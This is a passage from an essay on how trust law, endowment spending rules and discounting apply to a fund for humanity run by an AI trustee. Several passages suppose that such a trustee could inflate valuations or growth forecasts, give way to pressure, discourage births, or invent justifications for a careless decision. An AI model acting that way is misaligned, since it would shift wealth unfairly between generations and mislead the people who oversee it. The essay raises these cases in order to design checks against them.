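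The example fund could own forests, water supplies or medical archives, and "special value" is too vague to protect them from a trustee that measures success in dollars. Suppose a forest would sell for $10 billion as timber and earns $100 million a year if left standing. Invested at a 5% return, the proceeds would earn $500 million a year, so selling would appear to be better by $400 million a year. If the forest also supplies a city's drinking water or contains species found nowhere else, the trustee can count those benefits only by putting a price on them, and a low guess would favour the sale.

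The clause should therefore list the kinds of goods the trustee must protect and specify a separate measure for each, such as litres of clean water or the number of surviving species. For anything irreplaceable, it should set a minimum that no financial gain can justify falling below. Where the list does not apply, the trustee should publish the non-financial effects of a large decision alongside the expected return, without combining them into one score.

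Pollard cites the Law Commission's view that pension trustees may consider non-financial factors if they have good reason to think that members share the concern and there is no risk of significant financial detriment. This test suits a pension fund, whose members joined to receive an income, but it is too narrow for a fund meant to benefit humanity. Preserving a forest or curing a rare disease may cost a lot and matter deeply to only some of the beneficiaries. The trust's terms would have to set an explicit limit on how much of the return the trustee may give up for such purposes. A limit of 10%, for example, would allow the trustee to spend up to $500 billion a year on them and reduce each person's payment by no more than $62.50.

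## Dividing a fund between those who take now and those who take later

Whatever a trustee holds back this year goes to somebody later, so even a prudent plan favours one group over another. Judges once used fixed formulas to divide family trusts between the income beneficiary and the remainder beneficiaries, but they now mostly tell trustees to be fair.

### Why the form of a return matters

The Law Commission compares capital to a tree and income to its fruit. But inflation can reduce what the capital is worth even if the trustee pays out only the income. Suppose $1 million of bonds pays 5% a year while prices rise by 3%. If the trustee pays out all the interest for thirty years, the fund will still hold $1 million, but that will buy only as much as about $412,000 does today. The economist John Hicks defined income as the most a person can consume and still expect to be as well off afterwards.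 By that definition, the daughter in the family trust should get about $20,000 in the first year, but trust law treats the full $50,000 of interest as income.

High-yield assets favour the income beneficiary, while assets that grow in value favour the remainder beneficiaries. Some of the legal distinctions between income and capital are also rather arbitrary. A mine's earnings are generally income if it was already working when the trust began, but capital if it opened later. In one case, royalties from books an author had published were income, while royalties from books the trustees published after the author's death were capital.

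Because a return's label as income or capital decides who gets it, trustees have to consider what form returns will take before they invest. They may turn down the investment with the best overall return because too much of it would come as growth. An AI trustee with large shareholdings could also influence the labels by pressing companies to pay dividends or retain profits. Either would move money between current and later beneficiaries without the trust's accounts showing a decision to do so.

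### Two formulas that England gave up

#### Selling assets that wear out

*Howe v Earl of Dartmouth* (1802) dealt with assets that pay well for a while and then lose their value. Suppose a will leaves a patent in trust for a daughter and then for her children. The patent is valued at £100,000, pays £13,000 a year and expires in ten years. If the trustees keep the patent, the daughter collects £130,000 and her children get nothing.

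The first part of the rule required the trustees to sell such an asset and buy safer, authorised investments with the proceeds. At 4%, these would pay the daughter £4,000 a year and leave £100,000 for her children. Judges presumed that the person who made the will wanted this. The rule covered only what was left of the estate after debts and specific gifts, and it did not apply to land or to investments the trustees had authority to make.

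A sale might take time, so the second part of the rule limited what the daughter received in the meantime. According to the Law Commission's 2004 consultation paper, she got a fixed percentage of the asset's estimated value, and the trustees added any surplus to capital. If the patent earned £13,000 a year, she would get £4,000, and the trustees would invest the other £9,000 and pay her the income from that too. If the patent earned less than £4,000 one year, the trustees could not make up the difference from capital, so she would have to wait for a later surplus or the sale.

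#### Splitting a payment that arrives late

*Re Earl of Chesterfield's Trusts* (1883) dealt with the opposite problem. Some assets, such as a life insurance policy, pay nothing for years and then produce a lump sum. If the trustees delayed selling such an asset for the good of the whole trust, the income beneficiary received no income from it in the meantime, and the rule from this case compensated her when the money came in.

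Suppose the trustees receive £100,000 ten years after the trust began. Ignoring tax, they would:

1. Work out what sum, invested at 4% compound interest when the trust began, would have grown to £100,000 by now. This is £100,000 ÷ 1.04¹⁰, or about £67,556.
2. Keep that sum as capital for the remainder beneficiaries.
3. Pay the other £32,444 to the income beneficiary as arrears of income.

The result depends heavily on the interest rate. She would get £17,965 at 2% and £44,161 at 6%. English courts had used 4% in every reported decision since 1920, and no relevant case had come up since the early 1960s. A trustee free to choose the rate would in effect choose how to divide the money.

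#### Why Parliament dropped them

Parliament disapplied both rules for new trusts in 2013. According to the official notes to the statute, the Ministry of Justice's *Trusts (Capital and Income) Act 2013* (2013), professionally drafted trusts generally excluded the rules already. Where the rules did apply, trustees either ignored them or had to do complex calculations over very small sums.

Since 2000, English trustees have been able to buy almost any investment, which left little that *Howe* required them to sell. Shares also often paid dividends of less than 4%, so a rule meant to limit what the income beneficiary received could entitle her to more than the shares earned.

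Under the new law, the daughter keeps all £13,000 a year from the patent for as long as the trustees hold it. The late £100,000 is all capital, so she receives only the income it earns from then on. A settlor who prefers the old rules can still write them into the trust.

The Law Commission had recommended abolition in 2009, but it accepted that removing the rules without a replacement could be unfair. Edward Nugee, a barrister who answered its consultation, pointed out that an income beneficiary who had waited years for a large sum might have a justifiable claim to part of it. The Commission wanted to give trustees a general power to allocate receipts between income and capital, but did not recommend one because the tax authority would have taxed trusts with that power less favourably.

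Neither formula covered an ordinary share that paid too little. In the Canadian case *Re Smith*, which the Law Commission discusses in the consultation paper, a man put shares in the Imperial Oil Company into a trust that paid the income to his mother. He would get the shares back if he outlived her. The shares rose in value but paid little, and when the trustees asked him about this, he told them not to sell. The Ontario courts held that the trustees had breached their duty to his mother by doing as he asked, even though the trust's terms let them keep the shares. Some commentators think a later decision of Canada's Supreme Court undermined this ruling. The Commission thought the result was right in principle but could not reconcile it with earlier cases.

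### Moving money between income and capital

Many American states adopted a more general solution. Their laws follow a model law, the Uniform Principal and Income Act of 1997, which lets trustees move money between income and principal (the American word for capital).

Suppose the trustee of the daughter's $1 million can choose between two portfolios. The first pays 4% in interest and doesn't grow. The second pays a 1% dividend and grows by 5%, so its total return is 6%. Without a power to adjust, the second would cut the daughter's income from $40,000 to $10,000. With the power, the trustee can buy the second portfolio and move $30,000 from principal to income. The daughter still gets $40,000 in the first year, and the fund grows by $20,000. If the trustee keeps paying her 4% of the fund, her children will have about $1.8 million after thirty years instead of $1 million. The second portfolio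 probably carries more risk, but the power lets the trustee judge it on risk and total return, an approach lawyers call total return investment.

The Law Commission lists three conditions for using the power. The trustee must invest as a prudent investor would. The trust's terms must tie the beneficiary's payments to its income. Applying the ordinary labels of income and capital must produce a result that isn't fair and reasonable to all the beneficiaries. A court can change the trustee's decision only if it was an abuse of discretion. The notes to the model law say that trustees need not be perfect, but must make conscious decisions in good faith and with proper motives.

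Some states protect trustees even further. Under Florida's version, reproduced in Public.Law's *Fiduciary's power to adjust*, trustees have no duty to use the power or even to consider using it, and those who act in good faith are not liable whether or not they use it. This is reasonable for a relative who manages a small trust and could face a complaint from either side of the family, but it would be far too lenient for the example fund. Moving 1% of the fund from capital to income would transfer $1 trillion in a year, and an enforcer would find it very hard to prove that an AI had acted in bad faith. An AI trustee should have to consider an adjustment every year and publish its reasons for making one or not.

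### Paying a fixed percentage

In a unitrust, the trustee values the whole fund each year and pays the current beneficiaries a fixed percentage of it, whether the return came as dividends, rent or growth. Current and later beneficiaries both gain when the fund does well, so they no longer have opposite interests in what the trustee buys.

They still disagree about the percentage. The table shows the example fund if it earns a steady 5% after inflation and the population stays at 8 billion.

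| Yearly payout | First payment per person | 50th payment per person | Total of 50 payments | Fund after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $375 | $990 | $31,717 | 2.69 times its starting size |
| 4% | $500 | $814 | $32,232 | 1.64 times |
| 5% | $625 | $625 | $31,250 | 1.00 times |
| 7% | $875 | $325 | $27,818 | 0.36 times |

The last column comes from compounding the difference between the return and the payout. At a 3% payout, the fund grows by 2% a year, so after 50 years it is about 2.69 times its original size (1.02⁵⁰). At a 7% payout, it shrinks by 2% a year.

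The 7% payout starts highest, but from the 18th year it pays less than the 5% payout, and over fifty years it pays the least in total. Someone with ten years to live would still sensibly prefer it, because they would collect about $8,000, compared with $4,100 from the 3% payout. A unitrust therefore settles the argument about what to buy, and leaves the two groups to argue only about the payout percentage.

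States have handled that number differently. According to the Law Commission in 2009, Pennsylvania fixed the rate at 4%, while Delaware let the trustee choose between 3% and 5%. In Ohio, a trustee could raise the income beneficiary's share to as much as 4% of the fund, and nobody could challenge the increase as improper. Delaware's range of two percentage points would let the example fund's trustee choose to have anywhere from $100 trillion to $269 trillion left after fifty years.

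Pennsylvania also used the fund's average value over three years, which makes payments steadier. If the example fund were worth $100 trillion for two years and then fell to $70 trillion, a 4% payout would drop from $500 per person to $350. With averaging, it would drop only to $450. The extra $100 per person would come out of capital, since the total payout would be about 5.1% of the fund's reduced value.

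The fixed percentage works badly if the trust has only one main asset, such as a farm, or owns things that are hard to value. This is a problem for a fund that might own forests and medical archives. It is worse if the trustee does the valuing, because a high valuation raises payments now at the expense of later ones. If an AI trustee overvalued everything by 10%, a 4% payout would really be 4.4%. After fifty years, the fund would be about $30 trillion smaller than with accurate valuations, even though the trustee had kept to the official rate. Valuers who don't answer to the trustee should therefore set the figures.

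### What "due regard" requires

The formulas and powers are all ways to carry out the duty of impartiality in section 803 of the Uniform Trust Code, the model for the Maine Legislature's rule. That section's phrase "due regard" doesn't specify how much each beneficiary should get.

Some states have added an explanation of impartiality. Under Pennsylvania's version, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Impartiality*, the trustee need not treat the beneficiaries equally but must treat them equitably, in light of the trust's purposes. The Illinois General Assembly's *Impartiality* requires trustees to respect any sign that the settlor meant to favour someone. Lorman's *Trust Administration in Illinois* quotes an influential summary of American trust law that calls it "overly simplistic, and therefore misleading" to equate impartiality with equality.

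Giving one beneficiary the income and the next the capital can divide a fund's value unequally. Suppose the daughter receives the income of $50,000 a year for thirty years and her children then receive the original $1 million. Discounted at 5% a year, her payments are worth about $769,000 today and the children's $1 million is worth $231,000. To split today's value equally, the trustee would have to pay her only about 2.4% of the fund each year. If she died after ten years, the original arrangement would give her children 61% of the value. The trustee doesn't know how long she will live, and no court would expect it to aim for 2.4%.

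A trustee can comply with section 803 in many ways. It would clearly breach the duty if it never considered one group, or if it favoured a group for a reason unconnected with the trust's purposes. In other cases, a court would mostly look at how the trustee reached its decision.

### The Nestle family's trust

*Nestle v National Westminster Bank*, cited earlier for the bank's poor investing, was also a dispute about favouritism. William Nestle's will gave his widow £1,500 a year, and after her death his sons, George and John, each received the income from half of the fund. Georgina Nestle, the only grandchild, was to receive the capital. She claimed that with proper management the £269,203 she received would have been well over £1 million.

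The bank misread a clause that let it buy shares in "any Railway or other Company", thinking it covered only companies like the ones Nestle had owned. Until the widow died in 1960, the only shares in the fund that paid her were in banks and insurance companies. In the England and Wales Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Dillon called the bank's failure to get legal advice "inexcusable".

Georgina's complaint of favouritism concerned the years after 1960. George lived in Tanganyika and then Malta, and John moved to Cyprus in 1969. Both pressed the bank to buy British government bonds, because people living abroad paid no British income tax on the interest from certain issues. Dillon said John had "bullied the Bank continually". By 1961 the bank had put 69% of George's half into fixed-interest investments. Between 1961 and George's death in 1972, those investments rose by 10%, while the company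 shares in his half rose by 78%.

The bonds also escaped tax when each son died, which helped Georgina, so this was not a plain case of favouring the sons. At John's death the bonds were worth £123,700, and taxable investments would have had to be worth £259,953 to leave her as much. The judges were not persuaded that she would have done better if the bank had refused the sons' requests.

Her claim for the earlier period also failed. Her lawyer argued that the bank had at least cost her the chance of a better result from a wider range of shares. Dillon replied that courts compensate people for a lost chance when nobody can prove what would have happened. She could have brought evidence of how a more varied portfolio would have performed, but had not, though he accepted that doing so would have been difficult and expensive. He added that if the bank had bought only bonds before 1960, the loss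 would have been clear and the court would have ordered fair compensation.

Lord Justice Leggatt agreed that the claim had to fail, but said that no testator who knew of the case would choose this bank to manage investments effectively. He said that a trustee is judged less by success than by "absence of proven default".

#### Scales or fairness

Older cases told trustees to hold the scales evenly between the two groups. At Georgina's trial, Mr Justice Hoffmann preferred to say that a trustee must "act fairly" when an investment decision affects the groups differently. The image of scales implies one correct position and a measurable distance from it, whereas Hoffmann thought trustees had a wide discretion. On appeal, Lord Justice Staughton saw no significant difference between acting fairly and acting impartially, and Dillon found no need to decide whether there was one.

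Both Hoffmann and Staughton thought that a trustee could consider the beneficiaries' personal circumstances. Staughton gave the example of an income beneficiary who is very poor while the remainder beneficiary is already rich. The trustee could then favour income, but should check the facts first. The person the bank sent to Cyprus to interview John came back with conflicting and incomplete information, and John turned out to own £330,000 of investments in Guernsey.

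The Law Commission took a stricter line in 2004 when it proposed its power of allocation. It wanted trustees to ignore personal circumstances when using the power, because otherwise they would be choosing between people's claims rather than correcting an imbalance in the accounts. Considering those circumstances might also change how the trust was taxed. The tax point is specific to Britain, but the distinction between choosing and correcting is useful for an AI trustee. An AI might be very good at estimating who needs money most, and letting it act on those estimates gives it much more power than letting it correct for a year of low dividends. If the settlor wants the trustee to consider need, the settlor should write that into the terms, along with the evidence the trustee must have.

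### What drafters still have to decide

Trust law therefore requires trustees to consider both groups and offers some default formulas, but it doesn't prescribe a single correct division. The Law Commission noted that courts had very rarely had to say what a fair balance means, and took this as a sign that trustees generally manage with common sense. *Nestle* suggests that cases may instead be rare because suing is so hard. Georgina lost after seven days of oral evidence and then eight days on appeal, which would discourage most people from suing.

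The Commission also decided against giving trustees a list of factors to consider. It accepted that a list could help them, but worried that they would neglect anything not on it and that beneficiaries would sue over every omission. The American model law does include a list. An AI has less excuse than a busy relative for overlooking an unlisted factor, and a list would give an enforcer something definite to check. The example fund should therefore have one, along with an instruction to record any other factor that affected the decision.

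A unitrust suits the example fund better than the traditional split between income and capital. The settlor or a legislature should set the percentage, because a trustee that sets it can decide how much each group gets. The percentage is harder to set for a fund with no final beneficiary, such as an endowment or a fund for future generations, but the settlor or legislature should still set it rather than leave it to the AI. The terms could let the trustee depart slightly from a normal rate of 4%, say to between 3.5% and 4.5%, if it publishes its reasons beforehand, though each half-point would still move $500 billion a year.

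George and John Nestle pressed the bank for years to improve their incomes. Testers could check whether an AI gives way to similar pressure by giving it the same fund and the same facts twice, with frequent complaints from the current beneficiaries in one version and from a representative of the later ones in the other. If the complaints contain no new information, the payout should be the same in both. Once the fund is running, enforcers should look for adjustments that always go in one direction, and for assets that repeatedly sell for less than the value used to calculate the payments.

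## Extending impartiality to future generations

A fund for humanity has no final beneficiary, so its trustee has to be fair to an unknown number of generations. Universities with permanent endowments and governments that saved oil revenue have long faced this problem.

### Spending rules at a university and two oil funds

In 1974 the economist James Tobin described the people who run a permanent endowment as "guardians of the future against the claims of the present". He wanted to know how much an institution that expects to last forever can spend each year without having to cut back later. Yu, in *Yale’s endowment, explained*, describes how Tobin's own university answers the question. Yale aims to spend 5.25% of its endowment a year, but it phases in changes with a formula:

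This year's spending = 80% of last year's spending + 20% of (5.25% × the endowment's value two years ago)

Suppose the endowment has been steady at $40 billion, so Yale spends $2.1 billion a year, and it then falls to $30 billion and stays there. In the first year that the formula reflects the fall, spending drops by only 5%, to about $2 billion. Spending takes about three years to get halfway to its new long-run level of $1.575 billion. This spares current students and staff a sudden cut, but it leaves less money for later ones if the endowment never recovers.

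Student campaigners wanted Yale to spend more. Yu calculates that because the endowment had earned 12% a year over the decade to June 2022, Yale could have spent another 3% of it each year without reducing its real value. Yale's investment office replied that those ten years were unusually good. So far the office looks right, because the returns listed in Chief Investment Officer's *Yale Endowment Returns 11.1% in Fiscal 2025* work out at about 6.1% a year over the following three years, well below the 9.25% Yale was targeting to cover spending and inflation. Most universities have a similar rule. In a survey by Cambridge Associates, *Spending Policies and Practices* (2026), 71% of colleges and universities spent a percentage of market value, usually averaged over several years.

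Norway does something similar for a whole country. All of the state's net cash flow from petroleum goes into a fund, and only parliament can take money out. According to *The Norwegian Fiscal Policy Framework*, from Norway's Ministry of Finance, withdrawals should over time match the return the government expects after inflation. The government estimated that return at 4% in 2001 and lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017. The change reduced the amount the present generation could take from a fund of any given size by a quarter.

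The fund has done better than either estimate. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Key figures* puts its return from 1998 to 2025 at 4.3% a year after inflation and costs. If that continued, a 3% withdrawal would leave the fund growing by 1.3% a year for later generations. The government proposed to spend 608.4 billion kroner in 2027, which is 2.7% of the fund according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026). A budget deal in November added 7.4 billion, as Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026) reports. NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026) gives the fund's value at the end of September as 22,014 billion kroner, so the two sums together are about 45 billion below 3% of the fund. The gap is deliberate, because the government wants to stay under 3% in good and normal times so that it can go over in a crisis. The IMF still worries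 that a large fall in the fund would force either sudden budget changes or excessive withdrawals.

Alaska's Permanent Fund, which receives at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties, gives later generations weaker protection. Each year, the state can withdraw up to 5% of the fund's average value over five years, leaving out the most recent year. For fiscal 2027, the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska’s Largest Renewable Financial Resource* averages the values from 2021 to 2025 to get $79.9 billion, which allows a withdrawal of $4.0 billion. The fund had grown to $91.9 billion by June 2026, so this withdrawal is about 4.3% of its value at that point.

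The weakness is in how Alaska divides the fund. The state constitution protects the principal, but a simple majority of legislators can spend the accumulated earnings. Legislators are supposed to move some earnings into the principal each year to offset inflation. The fund returned 12.42% in fiscal 2026, yet they moved nothing for the second year in a row, according to Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026). The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials* (2026) estimates the missed transfer at $1.5 billion. That money stayed where current legislators could still spend it, although the fund's total size didn't change.

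Alaskans' yearly dividend once followed a formula too. Lawmakers abandoned that formula, which they widely consider unaffordable, and now choose the amount each year (Fortune, 2025). The latest payment is $1,000 plus $200 in energy relief, for nearly 600,000 residents (Newsroom America, 2026). The example fund's terms should therefore make any transfer that protects later people automatic, and require a public decision to stop it.

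These institutions all hold widely diversified investments and say they are protecting the future, but they disagree about how much the present generation can withdraw. Each person in the example fund would receive $375 a year at Norway's 3% rate and $656 at Yale's 5.25%.

### The planetary trust

In *The Planetary Trust* (1984), the legal scholar Edith Brown Weiss applied the idea of a trust to everything one generation leaves to the next. Under this trust, each generation must preserve the diversity of the planet's resources and pass the planet on in no worse condition than it received it. Every generation is therefore both a beneficiary of the trust and a trustee for later generations.

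A trustee who is also a beneficiary has a conflict of interest, and here the people it would harm are not yet born and can't object. An AI trustee wouldn't belong to any generation, so it wouldn't be deciding its own share. But the people who build it, oversee it and can switch it off would all be alive now, and they could pass their own preferences on to it.

American courts enforce a narrower duty under the public trust doctrine, which requires a government to hold certain natural resources, traditionally navigable waters and the land beneath them, for the public. The Nelson Institute's *Public trust and intergenerational equity* traces the doctrine to an 1842 Supreme Court decision. In the best-known case, *Illinois Central Railroad v Illinois* (1892), the Court let Illinois take back a large part of Chicago's harbour bed that its legislature had given to a railway. Wood and Torres, in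 *George Perkins Marsh*, describe the government's duty as owed to future citizens as well as present ones.

The doctrine is useful for undoing a terrible transfer, but it doesn't set a limit on how much people can use each year. Other legal models leave the same gap. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic (2008) found that guardianships and trusteeships for future generations often require decision-makers to weigh present interests against future ones, so someone still has to choose how much weight each gets.

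### Keeping each person's share constant

Weiss's standard of "no worse condition" could mean that the fund keeps its total value or its value per person. If the population is growing, only the second gives each later person as much as each earlier one.

Suppose that each year a fund earns a return *r*, pays out a share *p* and serves a population that grows at a rate *n*. The fund grows at a rate of *r* − *p*, so its value per person stays the same only if *r* − *p* = *n*. The payout share must therefore be *p* = *r* − *n*.

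With a 5% return and 1% population growth, the example fund can pay out 4% a year, or $500 per person. After a year it holds $101 trillion for 8.08 billion people, which is still $12,500 each. If the trustee paid out the full 5% instead, the first payment would be $625 per person, but payments per person would fall to $380 after fifty years and $231 after a hundred. Population growth is already below 1%, and many demographers expect it to stop this century, which would let the payout rise to 5%. If the population then shrank by 0.5% a year, the trustee could pay 5.5%.

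### When a later dollar is worth less

Constant payments are fair if a dollar does as much good in 2126 as it does now. It probably won't, because people may be much richer by then. Economists adjust for this with a formula that goes back to work by the mathematician Frank Ramsey in 1928:

discount rate = pure time preference + aversion to inequality × growth

Pure time preference is the yearly rate at which someone's wellbeing counts for less only because they live later. Growth is the yearly rise in what each person consumes. Aversion to inequality measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If this aversion is 1.5, an extra dollar is worth about 2.8 times (2^1.5) as much to someone who consumes half as much.

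A positive time preference is very hard to reconcile with the duty of impartiality. At 1% a year, a person living a century from now counts 37% as much as a person living today, only because they were born later. Pigou (1932), in *The Economics of Welfare*, called government "the trustee for unborn generations" and wanted it to protect them from "our irrational discounting". Tobin likewise assumed that an endowment's trustees have no time preference. The examples below therefore set time preference to zero.

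If growth is 2% a year and aversion to inequality is 1.5, the discount rate is 3%. The fund earns 5%, so saving does more good than paying out. A dollar invested for thirty years becomes $4.32. People will then be 1.8 times as rich, so each of those dollars will do about 41% as much good as a dollar does today. The saved dollar therefore does as much good as $1.77 would do now.

If growth is 15% a year, the discount rate is about 22.5% (23.3% if compounded once a year). People would be 66 times richer in thirty years, and the $4.32 would do less good than one cent does now. An impartial trustee would then favour the living because they are poorer, even though the calculation counts every generation equally. With a 5% return, the trustee would favour the living only if growth exceeded about 3.3%.

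The world economy has never grown at anything like 15% a year, though some economists think AI that can do most human work could make this happen. A trustee who puts that number into the formula needs to forecast returns together with growth, because the companies the fund owns would probably be growing quickly too. A return of 25% would make saving the better choice again.

Growth also has to reach the beneficiaries. If the owners of AI companies received nearly all of it and most other people lost their wages, total output could rise by 15% a year while the typical person's consumption fell by 2%. The formula would then give most people a discount rate of minus 3%, which would be a strong reason to save for them.

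The case for paying people now applies mostly to the poor. With aversion to inequality set at 1.5, a dollar does about 32 times as much good for someone living on $3 a day as for someone living on $30. A trustee that used the formula to move money between generations, but paid rich and poor the same, would be applying its concern about inequality between generations but not within them. The ease of checking equal payments could justify this, but the trust's terms should state that reason.

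#### Uncertain growth

Suppose growth is equally likely to be 2% or 15%, and the fund earns 5% either way. A dollar saved for thirty years does as much good on average as 89 cents today, so paying it out now is slightly better. A dollar saved for a hundred years does as much good as $3.37 today. In both cases, nearly all the benefit comes from the slow-growth scenario, because an extra dollar does little good in a rich world. The trustee therefore has a reason to keep part of the fund as insurance against slow growth, even if it expects a boom.

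#### Always waiting

Under the slow-growth calculation, if saving beats paying out this year, it will probably do so next year as well, so a trustee that followed the formula strictly could postpone payments for generations. That would breach the duty of impartiality, which forbids ignoring either the living or their descendants. Trust law also has separate limits on saving up income. The formula is therefore better used to adjust the payout within a range around 4% than to replace that range.

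### Where the family trust stops being a guide

#### Nobody has fixed the shares

The example fund may have no settlor to decide who gets what, or its settlor may be a company or legislature whose members all belong to the present generation and stand to gain from a high payout.

One reply is that the money already belongs to everyone, so no settlor needs to give it. Widerquist, in *The people's endowment*, proposes a permanent public fund that spends half its revenue on government services and pays the other half to everyone, partly in recognition of their shared ownership of common resources. If later people are owners too, an equal share per person is a natural default. A more practical reply is that a living generation can bind itself, at least for a while, as the Norwegians who voted for the 2001 rule did when they gave up money they could have spent. Neither reply proves that 4% is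 correct, but a constant share per person at least doesn't single out any generation for special treatment.

#### Nobody knows how many people there will be

A trustee can't divide today's capital of $100 trillion equally among all future people without knowing how many there will be. If there will be a trillion, each would get $100.

The payout rule avoids this problem because it needs only the current rate of population growth, which the trustee can update every year. The rule fails if the population grows faster than the fund earns, since the payout would then be zero or less. This could happen if the terms counted digital minds as people, because software can be copied in minutes. The terms should set a minimum payout for that case and require a new decision about who counts as a beneficiary before the trustee admits any new kind of beneficiary.

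#### The trustee's choices affect who is born

A payment might lead a couple to have a child a year earlier, and that child is a different person from the one they would have had later. Over a century, such changes spread until almost no one alive would have existed under a different policy.

The earlier plan pays everyone about $630 a year and empties the fund in a hundred years. Most of the people who would get nothing after that would never have been born under a more careful plan, so they can't say that the earlier plan made them worse off. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. It seems to threaten the idea of a duty to future people, because a breach of duty usually harms a particular person.

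Family trusts provide a good reply. The money the bank pays the daughter can also affect when she has children, but nobody would excuse the bank for losing the capital before her youngest was conceived. The bank owes its duty to whoever turns out to be a grandchild. The usual remedy is to restore what the fund lost, so a court doesn't need to compare any grandchild's life with the life they would otherwise have had. An enforcer of the example fund could ask for the same remedy.

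This reply addresses which people will exist, but not how many. Under the constant-share rule, a fall in population growth from 1% to zero raises the payout from $500 to $625. An AI told to maximise payments per person would have a reason to discourage births, perhaps through the projects it funds. Philosophers disagree about whether a larger population with less each is better or worse than a smaller one with more, and a trustee shouldn't settle that question for everyone. The trust's terms should forbid the AI from trying to influence how many children people have. Reviewers could also check its grants and investments for patterns that would reduce births.

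#### The line may end

A careful settlor of a family trust names a substitute beneficiary, such as a charity, in case there are no grandchildren. But if humanity dies out, nobody will be left to receive what the trustee saved.

The risk of extinction is a legitimate reason to discount the future. It enters the formula the same way as pure time preference, but it reflects the chance that later people won't exist, not a judgment that they matter less. If the risk is 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century, and the discount rate rises only from 3% to 3.1%. Even a risk of 1% a year would raise it only to 4%, which is still less than the fund earns. Only a risk above 2% a year would favour spending everything sooner.

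However, the formula treats the risk as fixed, and the trustee may be able to reduce it. Spending on pandemic prevention, for example, protects living people and makes it more likely that future people will exist. So a high risk may be a better argument for spending on prevention than for larger cash payments. Either way, the risk estimate affects how a lot of money is spent, so an outside body should make it. An AI trustee that made its own estimate could use a high number to justify almost any spending, including spending on itself.

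#### Some losses can't be repaid in money

A trustee that sold every forest it owned and invested the proceeds would violate Weiss's standard even if each person's share went up, because the standard requires preserving the diversity of resources as well as their total value.

Growth can also make goods such as forests more valuable. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them, but if forests become scarcer, each one that remains may matter more. Suppose the value people place on a forest's benefits rises by 3% a year. At a discount rate of 3%, the two cancel out, and the forest's benefits in 2126 count as much as the same benefits today. A trustee that discounted those future benefits like cash, without allowing for their rising value, would give them only about 5% of that weight.

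The minimum levels proposed for the prudence clause are one way to protect future generations. The objection is that nobody knows what people in 2126 will value, and protecting everything would prevent living people from using much of what they have. The case for protection is strongest where the loss would be permanent and keeping the option open requires little sacrifice. Extinction is permanent, for example, while a later generation could replace an ordinary office building.

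### Who should set the discount rate

Small changes in the formula's inputs can reverse its result, so whoever controls them can shift trillions of dollars between generations. If growth is 3%, an aversion to inequality of 1 gives a discount rate of 3%, while an aversion of 2 gives 6%. Because the fund returns 5%, the formula favours saving at the lower rate and spending at the higher one. Changing the growth forecast can have the same effect. With aversion at 1.5, raising the forecast from 3% to 4% moves the discount rate from 4.5% to 6%.

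Writing the rate into the trust's terms would prevent people with an interest in changing it from doing so. But the drafters would have to guess growth and returns far into the future. If Norway had permanently fixed its first estimate, its government would still be assuming an expected return of 4%.

Letting living people choose is more democratic, and they can correct mistakes, but they also have a stake in the outcome. Alaska's legislators have to balance a budget this year, and Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026) reports that the fund supplies about two-thirds of the state's unrestricted general revenue. Cutting the withdrawal would mean lower dividends, fewer services or higher taxes for people who vote.

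How averse to be to inequality is a moral judgment that forecasting can't settle, even though the AI might forecast growth and returns better than anyone else. An AI that chose the whole rate could also reach whatever payout it preferred by adjusting a growth forecast that nobody can disprove for decades.

It seems best to divide these decisions among the trust's terms, an elected body and the AI. The terms should set pure time preference at zero, apart from an allowance for extinction risk, and make the constant share per person the normal payout. A legislature or another elected body could choose the degree of aversion to inequality every ten years, perhaps between 1 and 2, with the agreement of the permanent representative of future people. Its choice could take effect five years later, so that the people making it gain less from favouring the present. The AI would forecast growth, returns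 and population, and publish its earlier forecasts alongside the actual results. If its growth forecasts were repeatedly too high, it would have been favouring the present, whether or not anyone intended this.

The terms could allow a payout above the normal range only after the typical beneficiary's consumption had already grown quickly for five years. This would stop the AI from emptying the fund because it predicted a boom. If the boom were real, though, the delay would reduce the good the money could do. At 15% growth, people's consumption doubles in five years, and a dollar held that long at a 5% return does less than half as much good as it would have done at the start. Drafters could shorten the wait once the AI's forecasts had been accurate for a decade or more.

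## Deciding when the trustee may refuse what a beneficiary wants

The payout determines how much the living generation receives in total, but a beneficiary may still want their share early or want to spend it on something the trustee considers foolish. Whether the trustee can refuse depends mainly on what that beneficiary is entitled to under the trust's terms.

### What a beneficiary can demand

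A beneficiary's strongest claim is to a fixed entitlement. The daughter in the family trust can demand her $50,000 a year and sue if the bank withholds it, whatever the bank thinks of her spending. vLex's *Rights Of A Discretionary Beneficiary And Liabilities Of The Trustee* explains that a beneficiary with a fixed entitlement has an ownership interest in the trust's assets. Other trusts pay only for stated needs, usually health, education and support. Under those terms, the daughter could probably make the bank pay for an operation but not for a yacht. In a discretionary trust, the trustee decides who receives what, within limits set by the terms.

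In *Gartside v Inland Revenue Commissioners* (1967), a tax case, the House of Lords considered what a beneficiary of a discretionary trust is entitled to. The beneficiary can require the trustees to consider paying them but can't claim any particular sum. Any money they receive comes "only because the trustees have decided to give it" to them.

Trustees who have a duty to distribute the money can't do nothing, however. *McPhail v Doulton* (1970) concerned a fund for a company's staff and their relatives. Lord Wilberforce said that if a court had to carry out the trust itself, it could appoint new trustees, let representatives of the beneficiaries draw up a plan, or order a distribution.

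The right to be considered can give a beneficiary very little protection in practice. In *Ashley Dawson-Damer v Grampian Trust Company Ltd* (2025), a Bahamian trustee had moved about 98% of a family's discretionary trust, some $402 million, into new trusts that excluded Ashley Dawson-Damer, the widow of one of the family's two brothers. Nobody consulted her, and she found out years later. The trustee had relied on old information about her finances from advisers, some of them hostile to her, who had relied on newspaper reports. The Privy Council held that the trustee had breached its duty by not properly considering her needs and wishes. It still let the transfers stand, because she was already very wealthy and could not show that proper consideration might have changed the result.

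An AI trustee could consider billions of people more carefully than this trustee considered one. But it would need a lot of personal information, and after a careless decision it could write a convincing account of why it would have decided the same way with proper care. Dawson-Damer's lawyer proposed a rule that would suit the example fund better: the trustee would have to decide again unless some compelling fact meant that any reasonable trustee would have reached the same result.

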